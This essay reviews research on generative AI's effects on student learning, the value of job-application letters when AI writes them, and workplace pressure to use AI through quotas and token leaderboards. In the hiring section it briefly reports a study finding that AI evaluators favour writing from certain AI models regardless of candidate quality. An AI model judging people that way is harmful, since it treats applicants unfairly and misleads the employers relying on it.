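De Simone and colleagues also estimated that participants' better English would raise their wages by 14%, based on what people with better skills earn in Kenya. Some of that gain may be positional, meaning that good English helps one applicant get a job that another would have had. That part of the gain would shrink if every school ran the programme, though the students would still know more English.

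### Two and a half years in a Chinese county

A review by Microsoft (2025) found few large studies of AI and learning and no long-term data. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) have since published a large, long-term study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. It followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, where AI use rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025.

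The economists did not assign anyone to use AI. They compared how students' results changed after they started using it with how results changed over the same months among students who never used it. If users' scores fall from 100 to 80 while non-users' scores stay at 100, the estimated effect is a 20% fall.

That is roughly what happened in the monthly closed-book exams within six months. Over the same period, homework scores rose by 18%, and the time spent on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell more slowly. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24% lower on the high school exam and 18% lower on the college exam. Those exams cover several years of material, some of which recent adopters had learned before they used AI.

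Something else, such as parents leaving home to find work, could have made students both turn to AI and do worse, as Gabriel Demombynes points out in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five non-users in the sample had a fall of more than 20% over six months. Future users and non-users also had nearly identical results before adoption. Such shocks are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect on monthly exams. The evidence on entrance exams is weaker because students sit them too rarely for the economists to check for earlier trends in the same way.

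The size of the effect is harder to accept. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, which is enormous for education research. The figure is so large partly because averages across seven to nine subjects vary less between students than scores in a single subject. In maths alone, scores fell by 0.84 standard deviations.

Strömberg and colleagues point out that their result is close to the Turkish one in percentage terms. But the two differ greatly in standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the gap between the two Turkish AI groups at only 0.18 standard deviations. The Chinese students used AI for much longer, which could account for the difference. Yet AI saved them less than three hours of homework a week, out of more than 40 hours of study. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the students probably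 had AI do other schoolwork too, and learned less in class because they had practised less. Until someone finds a similar effect elsewhere, we can be more confident that AI use lowered scores than that it lowered them by a fifth.

American data show a similar fall in study time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, and compared word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, with problems that use interactive graphs. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on the word problems fell by 31% among high school students and 27% among college students. It fell by 9% in middle school and did not detectably change in Grade 5. The high school figure is close to the 30% fall among the Chinese users, so students in both countries may well be using AI in the same way.

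### Doing the work and explaining it

In the Chinese study, how students used AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Among those who had used it for more than five months, 81% finished their homework faster than even the quickest non-users. They got high marks on their homework but did badly in exams. The economists conclude that these students were outsourcing their homework. The remaining users spent about as long on homework as non-users and did about as well in exams, although they had not been better students beforehand.

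Some readers took this as evidence that AI helps people who use it intelligently. *The 50 Percent Problem*, a critical essay on the study, objects that such students were rare and that AI brought them no visible benefit in exams. The second point is right, since they scored about the same as non-users who spent the same time on homework. Making the other students spend longer might not help either, because those who already did may also have had stricter parents or known better how to study with a chatbot.

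A study at Middlebury College provides better evidence of a benefit. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let half of the students use AI, and provided a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, though that estimate is less certain.

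Some of the first gain may come from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Without the students who admitted breaking the rules, the gain was 0.15. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

The economists then read the chat logs and sorted students by how they had used AI. The table shows how much each group differed from the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

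| Use of AI | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI | First test | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly explanations (61% of users) | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| Both (27%) | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| Mainly doing the work (9%) | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

Students who had AI do the work wrote much better essays at first, but the advantage had disappeared a week later. However, this group probably had only about seven members, and students chose how to use AI.

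Experiments that steer students towards one kind of use are more reliable. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, students steered towards using AI as an aid to their own work scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. One of the two exceptions was *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), which reports an experiment with 572 students. Written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. Access to AI had no overall effect either.

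The Middlebury and Chinese results can both be true because they measure different things. The Middlebury experiment showed that AI can help students learn more in a fixed time. Students there could save little time by using AI, because the session was short and most of them used all 35 minutes. In China, most students used AI to save time. Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

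Contractor and Reyes calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies, but many of these tested specially designed tutors. For example, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found that a supervised AI tutor in British classrooms corrected misconceptions as well as human tutors did, though its long-term effects are unknown. These studies show what a good tool can do, but students at home may use a different one.

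A far more optimistic review, which reported a gain of 0.867, is no longer credible. It was withdrawn, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. Critics had found that it overstated the effects and weighted its studies badly, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

The newer studies support the Turkish warning about unrestricted chatbots, but they also show that a student can learn from one. They provide less evidence about the latest models, because the Middlebury experiment took place in spring 2025 and the Chinese data end that June. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review of studies with college students, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. In China, the loss after five months of use shrank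 from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. Scores also recovered somewhat among students who had started in October 2022, so the improvement was not only due to a change in who was using AI. Better tools may have helped, or students and teachers may have adapted.

### Why students choose the answers

Contractor and Reyes offer a model of when a student hands an essay to AI. The student puts effort r into research and effort w into writing. With all the model's constants set to 1, for simplicity:

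- knowledge gained: K = r + w
- quality of the student's own essay: w + K
- cost of effort: (r² + w²)/2

The student wants knowledge and a good essay but dislikes effort. Without AI, the best choice is r = 2 and w = 3, which gives knowledge of 5 and an essay of quality 8. If AI writes the essay, the student's own work no longer improves the mark, so the best choice becomes r = 1 and w = 1, and knowledge falls to 2.

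The student will hand the essay over to AI if it can write one of quality 5.5 or better. The student accepts a quality well below 8 because it saves so much effort. An AI tutor can offset the lost learning, but only if it is very good. If AI doubled what students learned from each unit of research, those who wrote their own essays would reach a knowledge of 11, while those who handed them over would reach 5, the same as without AI.

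In the model, students delegate less when marks matter more. If the reward for essay quality doubles, AI has to reach a quality of 8 instead of 5.5 before they delegate, because students put more effort into their own essays. But the model assumes that a student can keep improving an essay by working harder. A student with one free evening may be unable to match what AI writes, and raising the stakes then makes AI more attractive.

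The model also leaves out classmates. If the instructor had graded on a curve, the Middlebury students who had AI do the work would have scored about 1.4 standard deviations higher than those who used it for explanations. A student who uses AI only as a tutor may therefore be harmed by classmates' AI use nearly as much as one who does not use it at all. A course graded on take-home essays seems to fit the prisoner's dilemma that Bursztyn and colleagues saw among parents.

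It fits the Chinese county less well. Closed-book exams there decide which schools and colleges students can enter, and the students who outsourced their homework fell behind in them. Non-users' scores did not fall as more classmates took up AI, so non-users probably rose in the rankings. A student who cared mainly about rank would have done better to stop outsourcing, whatever the others did. *The 50 Percent Problem* suggests that students feel trapped by classmates' better homework marks, but this would justify outsourcing only if homework counted more than the exams.

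The Chinese students may have wanted more free time, or may not have noticed that AI was hurting their exam scores. Scores fell gradually over six months, so the cause was easy to miss. Each teacher usually saw only one subject, where a fall of that size was less unusual. Strömberg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which students mistook the effort of active learning for a sign that they were learning badly. Free tutoring tools were available in China, but most students used general chatbots that gave quick answers.

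Students without AI can make the opposite mistake. At Middlebury, the control group thought access to AI would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 percentage points. The actual gain was 3.9 points, and students who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0. People who abstain may therefore feel more pressure to start than the benefits justify.

If Chinese students outsource work to AI because they do not know that it harms their learning, clear evidence about exam results might change their behaviour. Such evidence would probably have less effect on students whose grades depend on take-home essays.

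### Whether the lost skills still matter

Some skills that students lose may no longer be worth having. Few people regret being unable to work out square roots by hand. If the same becomes true of writing essays, b could be positive even though unaided scores fall, because students would save time and lose nothing they needed. The studies above cannot rule this out, because they measure what students can do without AI.

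Bastani and colleagues reply that AI makes mistakes and people have to check its work. This argument weakens as AI improves, although the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Straight Arrow News' *Is AI helping students learn* describes a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within three months of starting to use it. This is evidence that unused skills fade. Whether patients are worse off depends on how often clinicians have to work without AI, and on whether skilled clinicians catch more tumours than unskilled ones when both use AI.

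Basic knowledge may also help people learn from AI. In Nigeria, students with better earlier marks gained more from the sessions. Contractor and Reyes cite another study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. But the Middlebury students learned more about unfamiliar topics when they could use AI. The psychologist Dan Willingham, quoted in *The 50 Percent Problem*, therefore goes too far in advising people to use it only for what they already know how to do.

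Researchers could test directly whether a skill is still valuable to people who have AI. They would teach the skill to one group of students without AI and let another group have AI do the practice for them. Both groups would later use AI on a realistic task, such as advising a client, in which some of the AI's answers were wrong or the client had left out an important fact. If the group that learned without AI did better, the skill would still be valuable, but if the groups did equally well, it would matter less than schools assume.

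Wages would be a less reliable guide. The Chinese students who used AI early may earn less in ten years, but perhaps only because lower exam scores kept them out of good colleges. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon report that Dartmouth is interviewing employers about the skills that entry-level jobs now need. Employers may know which skills they look for when hiring, but it would be more informative to follow their hires and see whether those who write or calculate well without AI also do better work with it.

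## What happens to job applications when everyone uses AI

Job applicants who write well without AI may find this hard to prove. A tailored cover letter used to help. Economists call such a letter a signal, meaning something that takes effort to produce and that others use to judge a person's ability. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, and later economists applied it mostly to education. Its central condition is that able people can produce the signal with less effort than others.

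Suppose a tailored letter takes a strong applicant half an hour and a weak one three hours, because the weak applicant first has to work out what the job involves. If each would spend up to an hour to improve their chance of getting the job, only the strong applicant will write the letter, so the employer can tell the two apart. Now suppose AI can write an equally good letter for anyone in a minute. Both applicants send one, and the letters no longer help the employer tell them apart. Neither applicant can safely go back to a generic letter, because it would look careless beside the other's tailored one.

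This doesn't obviously leave people worse off. Writing letters was already partly a rat race, since one applicant's better letter could mean that another didn't get the job, and AI saves everyone time. The outcome depends on how much employers learned from letters and what they can use instead.

### What a tailored letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs such as building a website. They analyzed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application contained a short proposal, which served as a cover letter, and the worker's bid, an asking price between $30 and $250.

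The economists had an AI model score proposals from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the writer had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was, and four were about general qualities, such as clear English. The economists doubled the five job-specific scores, but set them to zero if the worker had sent an almost identical proposal elsewhere. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application.

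Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more, and this held when the economists compared applications by the same worker. Workers who spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired, so employers had good reason to care about tailoring. A proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26.

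| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Average proposal score, from 0 to 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Average time per application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |

Proposals' scores varied more than before, so the proposals did not all come to look the same. But higher-scoring proposals no longer predicted five-star work, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer see it in the text. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower, perhaps because some workers replaced the tool's tailored sentences with their own.

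### A simulated market without letters

Much else changed after ChatGPT's release, including how people write code. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and used it to simulate one in which proposals take no effort to write and reveal nothing. Employers in the simulation choose workers by price, reputation, country and how soon they respond.

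In this simulated market, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%. Workers' surplus, which is their pay minus the cost to them of applying and doing the work, falls by 4%, even though they no longer spend time on proposals. Employers gain less than 1%, because lower wages make up for hiring less able workers. Total surplus falls by only 1%.

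The most able workers lose for two reasons. Reputation and the other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers have little else to judge ability by. Able workers also tend to need somewhat higher pay to make a job worthwhile, which hurts them when employers give more weight to price. The worst affected are the able workers who need the highest pay, whom employers hire 24% less often.

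If these results are right, the average worker is in a collective trap. But the total loss is small compared with the redistribution. Weaker workers get more jobs, and some of them are probably better off.

However, the economists inferred ability from the time each worker spent on a proposal, assuming that effort is easier for able workers. They could therefore have mistaken free time for ability. The simulation also removes the signal completely, whereas real proposals in 2024 kept more than half their value to employers.

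The real market changed less than one might expect. The average winning bid fell by about 5%, as in the simulation, but bids in general fell too. Employers filled nearly as many of their posted jobs as before, and workers completed nearly as many. Either the loss of information did little harm, or AI hid some of the harm by helping less able workers do the jobs.

### One worker's gain and everyone else's loss

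In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see who had. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared how results changed for workers with and without access. It measured tailoring more simply than Galdin and Silbert did, by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

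In the latest version of their paper, from November 2026, the economists estimate that using the tool made letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored. They also estimate that having access to it raised a worker's chance of a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, by 5.2%. They say the callback estimate is not robust, and in an earlier draft the gain faded after about two months.

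The correlation between tailoring and callbacks across the whole market fell by 52%, although the tool wrote only 17% of letters. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still tailored their letters by hand benefited less from doing so.

The 5.2% is a gap between two groups, so it combines what workers with access gained and what the others lost. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall amount of interviewing, so suppose that the number of callbacks was fixed and that both groups started with the same chances. Workers with access sent about 85% of the applications. The 5.2% gap would then mean that they gained about 0.8%, while workers without access lost about 4.4%. This is the pure contest for rank from the classroom model, with p and q both at 5.2 and a peer share of 85%. In this example, most of the tool's benefit to a worker is avoiding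 the non-user cost, and the remaining gain would disappear if everyone had access.

A model in the earlier draft helps explain why applicants who don't use AI lose. Suppose productivity and luck each account for half the variation in letters. An employer who sees a letter one point above average then raises their estimate of the writer's productivity by half a point. Now suppose half of all applicants get a tool that adds one point to any letter. By the draft's formula, an employer who sees the same letter thinks there is a 56% chance that AI helped, and raises the estimate by only 0.22 points. An applicant who wrote it unaided loses more than half the credit for it. With the tool, the same applicant would have sent a letter two points above the old average, and the employer would have raised the estimate by 0.66 points.

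If everyone had the tool, employers would subtract a point from every letter, and this writer would be back at 0.5. A boost that is the same for everyone does no lasting damage to the signal. The damage lasts if AI helps some people more than others, as it did on Freelancer.com. Workers whose earlier letters had been one standard deviation more tailored than average gained less than half as much tailoring from access to the tool as the average worker.

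### Letters for a first office job

Employers on Freelancer.com can read a worker's reviews, but students applying for a first job have little to show beyond a CV and a cover letter. *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026) reports two field experiments on these letters.

In the first study, 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote an application letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. The economists let some of them use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies then graded the applications without knowing who had used it. Letters from the ChatGPT group scored more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and weaker applicants gained most, but the recruiters were no more likely to want an interview. AI had mainly improved standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion, while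 recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. The ChatGPT group's letters had 39% fewer grammatical errors but used longer words, so they seemed no clearer overall.

This suggests that a student who refused to use AI would have lost little. But 137 students are too few to rule out a modest effect on interviews, and they used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A newer assistant that asked an applicant good questions might write a much more convincing paragraph about their motivation.

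In the second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at spotting which letters had been written with AI help. When the economists told them which ones had, the recruiters rated the best unaided letters more highly and were more willing to interview the writers. Good writers would therefore benefit from proving that they had worked alone, but saying so would not help, because anyone can say it.

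Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate from a model that AI letters reduce the efficiency of hiring by up to 0.8%. This is close to Galdin and Silbert's estimate of 1%, but the two models describe different markets, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### When AI makes able people easier to spot

AI can also make a signal more informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that the effect depends on how much AI helps people with different levels of expertise.

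Even if AI improves experts' application letters more on average than novices', it can make the experts harder for employers to identify. Suppose two experts write letters that score 6 and two novices write letters that score 4. All four then use AI, which adds 1 and 5 points to the experts' letters and 0 and 4 points to the novices'. The experts gain more on average (3 points against 2), but their letters now score 7 and 11, while the novices' score 4 and 8. An employer who interviews the applicants with the two highest-scoring letters used to get both experts, and now gets one expert and one novice.

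In the formal model, the quality of a letter is

effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

Everyone ends up making the same effort, so the employer can subtract it. The rest is a mixture that the employer cannot separate. Let expertise and chance each have a variance of 1, and the boost a variance of 2, which are the values Cowgill and colleagues use for an illustration. Let c be the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if experts tend to gain more. The employer's average squared error in judging expertise is 0.5 without AI. With AI it is

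1 − (1 + c)² / (4 + 2c)

| Covariance, c | Average squared error with AI |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (novices gain more) | 0.92 |
| 0 (no relation) | 0.75 |
| 0.5 (experts gain somewhat more) | 0.55 |
| 1 (experts gain much more) | 0.33 |

AI helps the employer only if the covariance c is above about 0.62. Below that, the uneven boosts add more confusion than information. In principle, a strongly negative c would help too, because employers could then look for experts among the worst letters, but c cannot be that negative with these variances.

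Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches and 801 who judged them. Some writers posed as applicants for jobs in data science or consulting, and others as founders of businesses in retail or education. Each wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Employers and investors, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, estimated the chance that each writer had real experience. ChatGPT increased their errors by 4% to 9%. It also increased their interest in costlier checks, such as a background investigation, by 6% to 9%.

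However, ChatGPT made the judgments of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate. The experts among them may have known enough of their field's English vocabulary to direct ChatGPT well, while the novices did not. The experts' advantage may have shrunk since 2023 because newer models need less direction to write a convincing pitch.

In a podcast episode also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill suggested to Benzell and Fradkin that tests with a higher ceiling could be a remedy. Many tests have a top score that too many people can nearly reach, so AI mostly raises the scores of weaker candidates. On a test with a higher ceiling, such as an open-ended analysis of a dataset, experts with AI might do something that novices with AI could not. The test would need regular revision, since a task that only experts can do well with this year's AI may be easy for anyone with next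 year's.

### The arms race between applicants and employers

AI makes cover letters quicker to write, so people can also send more of them. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in applications in the year to 2025, according to a *New York Times* article that Cui and colleagues cite. AI is probably not the only cause, since a weaker job market would also lead people to apply more.

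Applicants may not have saved time overall. If the applications that Galdin and Silbert could time were typical, applicants together spent about 43 minutes on each job before ChatGPT and about 68 minutes afterwards. Each application took less time, but there were more than twice as many, and each job still went to at most one person. Employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, so many more went unread. Schools and employers could cap the number of applications.

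Employers' easiest response is to rely on things AI cannot write, such as a worker's reputation. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between reputation and callbacks rose by 22% after the tool's launch. This favours established workers, because newcomers need a first job to earn a reputation, and a good letter was one of the few ways to get that job without one.

Employers can also use AI to read AI-written applications. In a 2024 ResumeBuilder survey cited in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), seven in ten companies said they would use AI in hiring the following year. The paper reports that AI evaluators prefer the writing of certain AI models, regardless of the candidate's quality. If so, applicants have a reason to find out which model an employer's system prefers and write with that one, though this would help them only by putting them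 ahead of other applicants.

Better screening software may not solve the problem. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) derives a limit on what any screening rule can achieve when applicants know the rule and choose strategically what to report. An employer who wants more information than this limit allows has to get it some other way.

In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin recommends live conversations, live tests and short trial contracts. These should work in principle, because applicants who know the subject can answer questions on the spot much more easily than those who don't, at least if nobody can secretly consult AI. It is unclear how much of the lost information these methods would recover.

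Time and money are a bigger problem. A 15-minute call with each of 63 applicants would take an employer about 16 hours, for a job that pays about $108 on average. Paying five applicants to do the first tenth of that job, and then one of them to finish it, would raise the bill by 40%, to about $151. A day of interviews is easy to justify for a permanent position, where a bad choice can cost a company many thousands of dollars. But even a large company cannot interview everyone, and it may choose whom to interview from the same uninformative letters.

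Recommendations take less effort for the new employer because someone else has already observed the work. Judd Kessler, an economist writing for Knowledge at Wharton, describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen young people a recommendation letter from their summer job supervisor. Employment among them rose by 4.5% over the next year, and their earnings by 4.9% over four years. It doesn't matter if AI drafts such a letter, as long as the supervisor stands by it. However, some recipients may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to applicants without letters, and supervisors who recommended everyone would soon lose their credibility.

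Kessler also suggests that applicants show their interest by meeting employees for coffee or offering to attend an interview in person. These signals work because they take time that AI cannot save. But if every applicant has coffee with an employee, nobody stands out, and each has spent an hour instead of the few minutes that an AI letter takes. Meeting in person is also harder for people who live far away or care for children, which has little to do with how well they would do the job.

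The signals employers choose may also affect what people learn. In the traditional theory, people put too much effort into looking able. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) describes a model by Cetemen and Ozdenoren in which AI reverses this. When workers can easily produce and sell AI output, effort no longer signals ability, and workers of every type invest too little in skill. A student has more reason to learn to write if they expect a live test than if they expect employers to judge only polished letters.

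## Pressure to use AI at work, and who keeps the gains

Much of what people produce at work is useful to someone else, which is the best reason to doubt that using AI there is a trap. A better cover letter may help one applicant only at another's expense, but a correct diagnosis is worth just as much to a patient when other patients get one too. If AI helps workers produce more of what customers want, it could have a lasting benefit even if every worker feels pressure to keep up.

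### Output that customers want

A clear example is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, described in Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of studies up to March 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two readers check each image, or to screening supported by specialised AI software. With AI, the readers did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers rather than 262, without raising more false alarms. The number of cancers found between screenings also fell, from 93 to 82, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

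There is good evidence for AI assistants too. Imas cites a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a software company, who resolved about 15% more issues per hour with AI. Less experienced agents gained at least 30%. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found more mixed results. Agents with AI were faster and got better ratings, but customers were no less likely to come back with unsolved problems, so part of the improvement may have been in how the service felt.

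In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, some of them with an AI assistant. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated people and by 0.83 among the more educated, which closed about three-quarters of the gap between them. Most of the gap returned when they worked without AI. An employer gets better work from both groups, but the more educated workers lose some of their lead, and perhaps some of the higher pay that came with it.

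In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they used AI, but the tools were from early that year and much weaker than today's.

More output can also come at a rival's expense. Imas cites field experiments in which customer service chatbots raised online sales by 16%. If some of those customers would otherwise have bought from another shop, that part of the gain is positional. In book publishing, new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 and their average quality fell, but the top 1,000 releases each month in each category improved. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel estimate that readers could eventually gain 25% to 50% in consumer surplus. Authors now compete with three times as many new titles, so they could be in a rat race even though readers benefit.

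### How saved time becomes a higher target

Employees can be in the same position as those authors. Suppose a support agent answers 50 requests in a 40-hour week and could answer 60 with AI. The hours the agent then needs to work depend on whether the manager raises the weekly target, and by how much.

| Weekly target | Agent with AI | Agent without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50 requests | 33 hours | 40 hours |
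| Rises to 60 requests | 40 hours | 48 hours |

A higher target uses up the time that AI saved and adds eight hours of work for anyone without AI, as when the instructor doubles a reading assignment once students finish it faster. If AI also makes the work a little duller, every worker would be better off if nobody had it.

Agents could avoid this if they all kept quiet about their spare time. But if the manager promotes whoever answers the most requests, each agent has a reason to answer a few more than the others, and the manager soon learns how many they can handle.

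Whether this is a collective trap depends on who "all" includes. The agents are worse off, but customers get ten more answers a week from each of them. Removing AI would help the agents but make customers worse off, whereas a pay rise could leave both groups better off.

So far, there is little evidence that employers are taking back the time AI saves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in mid-2025. Those who had used AI at work in the past week said it cut their working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The economists found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time people saved and the change in their output, and concluded that workers mostly used the saved time for leisure on the job.

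That conclusion is plausible, since workers who saved time were more satisfied with their jobs even when their output was flat. But the correlation only shows that people who saved more time did not report a larger rise in output than others, so output could still have risen for both groups. The figures are also workers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong, and 36% of users said their output had fallen. Managers may not have noticed the spare time yet.

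Imas summarises a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked surveys of AI use to official Danish records of pay and hours, which do not depend on workers' estimates. The study covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects of more than 2% on pay or hours. Hours would probably have risen if higher targets had forced people to work longer, but the records would not show people working faster or doing unpaid overtime.

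Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues report more encouraging results for workers in a study of more than 12,000 European firms. They estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%, and found that firms that adopted it paid higher wages and did not cut jobs. Their data begin in 2019, however, so some of this AI was not the kind of assistant people now use.

| Study | Output | Working time | Pay |
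|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and Oh, South Korea | No link to time saved | Down 3.8% among recent users | No estimate |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | No estimate | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, Europe | Up 4% per worker | No estimate | Higher |

Studies of existing workers also miss people who never got a job. Imas cites American payroll data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers. AI may not explain all of this decline, because another study found that prospects in such occupations began to worsen in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

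Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* ("AI use enters performance reviews", 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes a company that raised its designers' targets. It told them to make more than 40% of their images with AI and asked for 18 AI-made stickers a week, twice their previous workload, although they might have to generate dozens of images to get one they could use. This is only one company, so we cannot tell how common such targets are.

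### Quotas and leaderboards

Some employers require workers to use AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office and sales staff access to an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send it at least 200 queries a month. Employees who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

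In April, 31% of employees used the assistant for the first time. But many were just filling the quota. Twelve percent of users sent exactly 200 queries, and 95% sent no more than 220. Queries surged towards the end of each month, and 31% of queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

In July, after complaints, headquarters halved the quota. The memo announcing the change was vague, so some branches switched at once, others later, and 15 had still not switched by December. The economists compared employees in branches that had switched with those in branches that had not. The lower quota cut monthly queries by 29 per person, or 30%, and about 90% of the lost queries were repeats or off-task. Sales staff sold 7% more.

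The fall in pointless queries is convincing, but the rise in sales is harder to explain. Seven percent of a working month is about 12 hours. If sales staff also made about 29 fewer queries, each query would have had to take 25 minutes for the saved time to account for the extra sales. The lower quota may have improved morale or led people to use AI better. The branches that switched may also have differed from the others in some other way, although sales in both groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The study also cannot show that having no quota would be best, since many employees might never have tried the assistant without one.

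A fixed quota is a burden, but it does not make employees compete as a leaderboard does, because one employee's 200 queries do not make it harder for anyone else to send 200. Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) ("When tokens become performance, employees are driven onto a new racetrack") describes a leaderboard that a Meta employee built. It covered more than 85,000 staff and listed the 250 who used the most tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill use. The leader used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, worth more than $1.4 million at list prices. At Amazon, employees found they could climb a similar ranking by giving AI pointless tasks.

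When an employee uses enough extra tokens to enter the top 250, someone else drops out. Jobs may also be at stake. Twenty-six employees have sued Meta, alleging that it counted AI use when deciding whom to lay off and did not pause the count during sick or maternity leave.

Both leaderboards are now gone, probably in large part because of cost. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one employee spent more than $150,000 on tokens in a month, and that Uber has capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T have also capped staff use. An employer that starts a wasteful contest usually pays for it and can end it.

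Employers have less reason to end such a contest if employees pay for the AI themselves. Huxiu reports that programmers at some small Chinese companies spend up to 1,000 yuan a month of their own money on AI. One complained that the company got the extra efficiency and the AI developer got the money, but the workload had not shrunk.

Pressure to use AI has outlasted the leaderboards. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* article, says some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that workers feel this pressure even when AI slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. A manager who believed these claims might raise targets for those workers and their colleagues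 to match time savings that do not exist.

Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its staff on AI but does not give them credit for saving time. This gives staff one less reason to exaggerate how much time AI saves them.

### When people hide their use of AI

Social pressure can also discourage people from using AI, because many think badly of those who rely on it. In a Wharton School and Gallup survey of nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28, completed in October 2025, 79% thought AI made people lazier and 62% worried that it made them less smart (Rogelberg, *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*).

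Young adults are using AI more all the same. Benjamin Lira Luttges, who led the research, suspects that this is because they prefer an immediate reward to a later one. If so, their growing use is a problem of self-control rather than the trap it might suggest.

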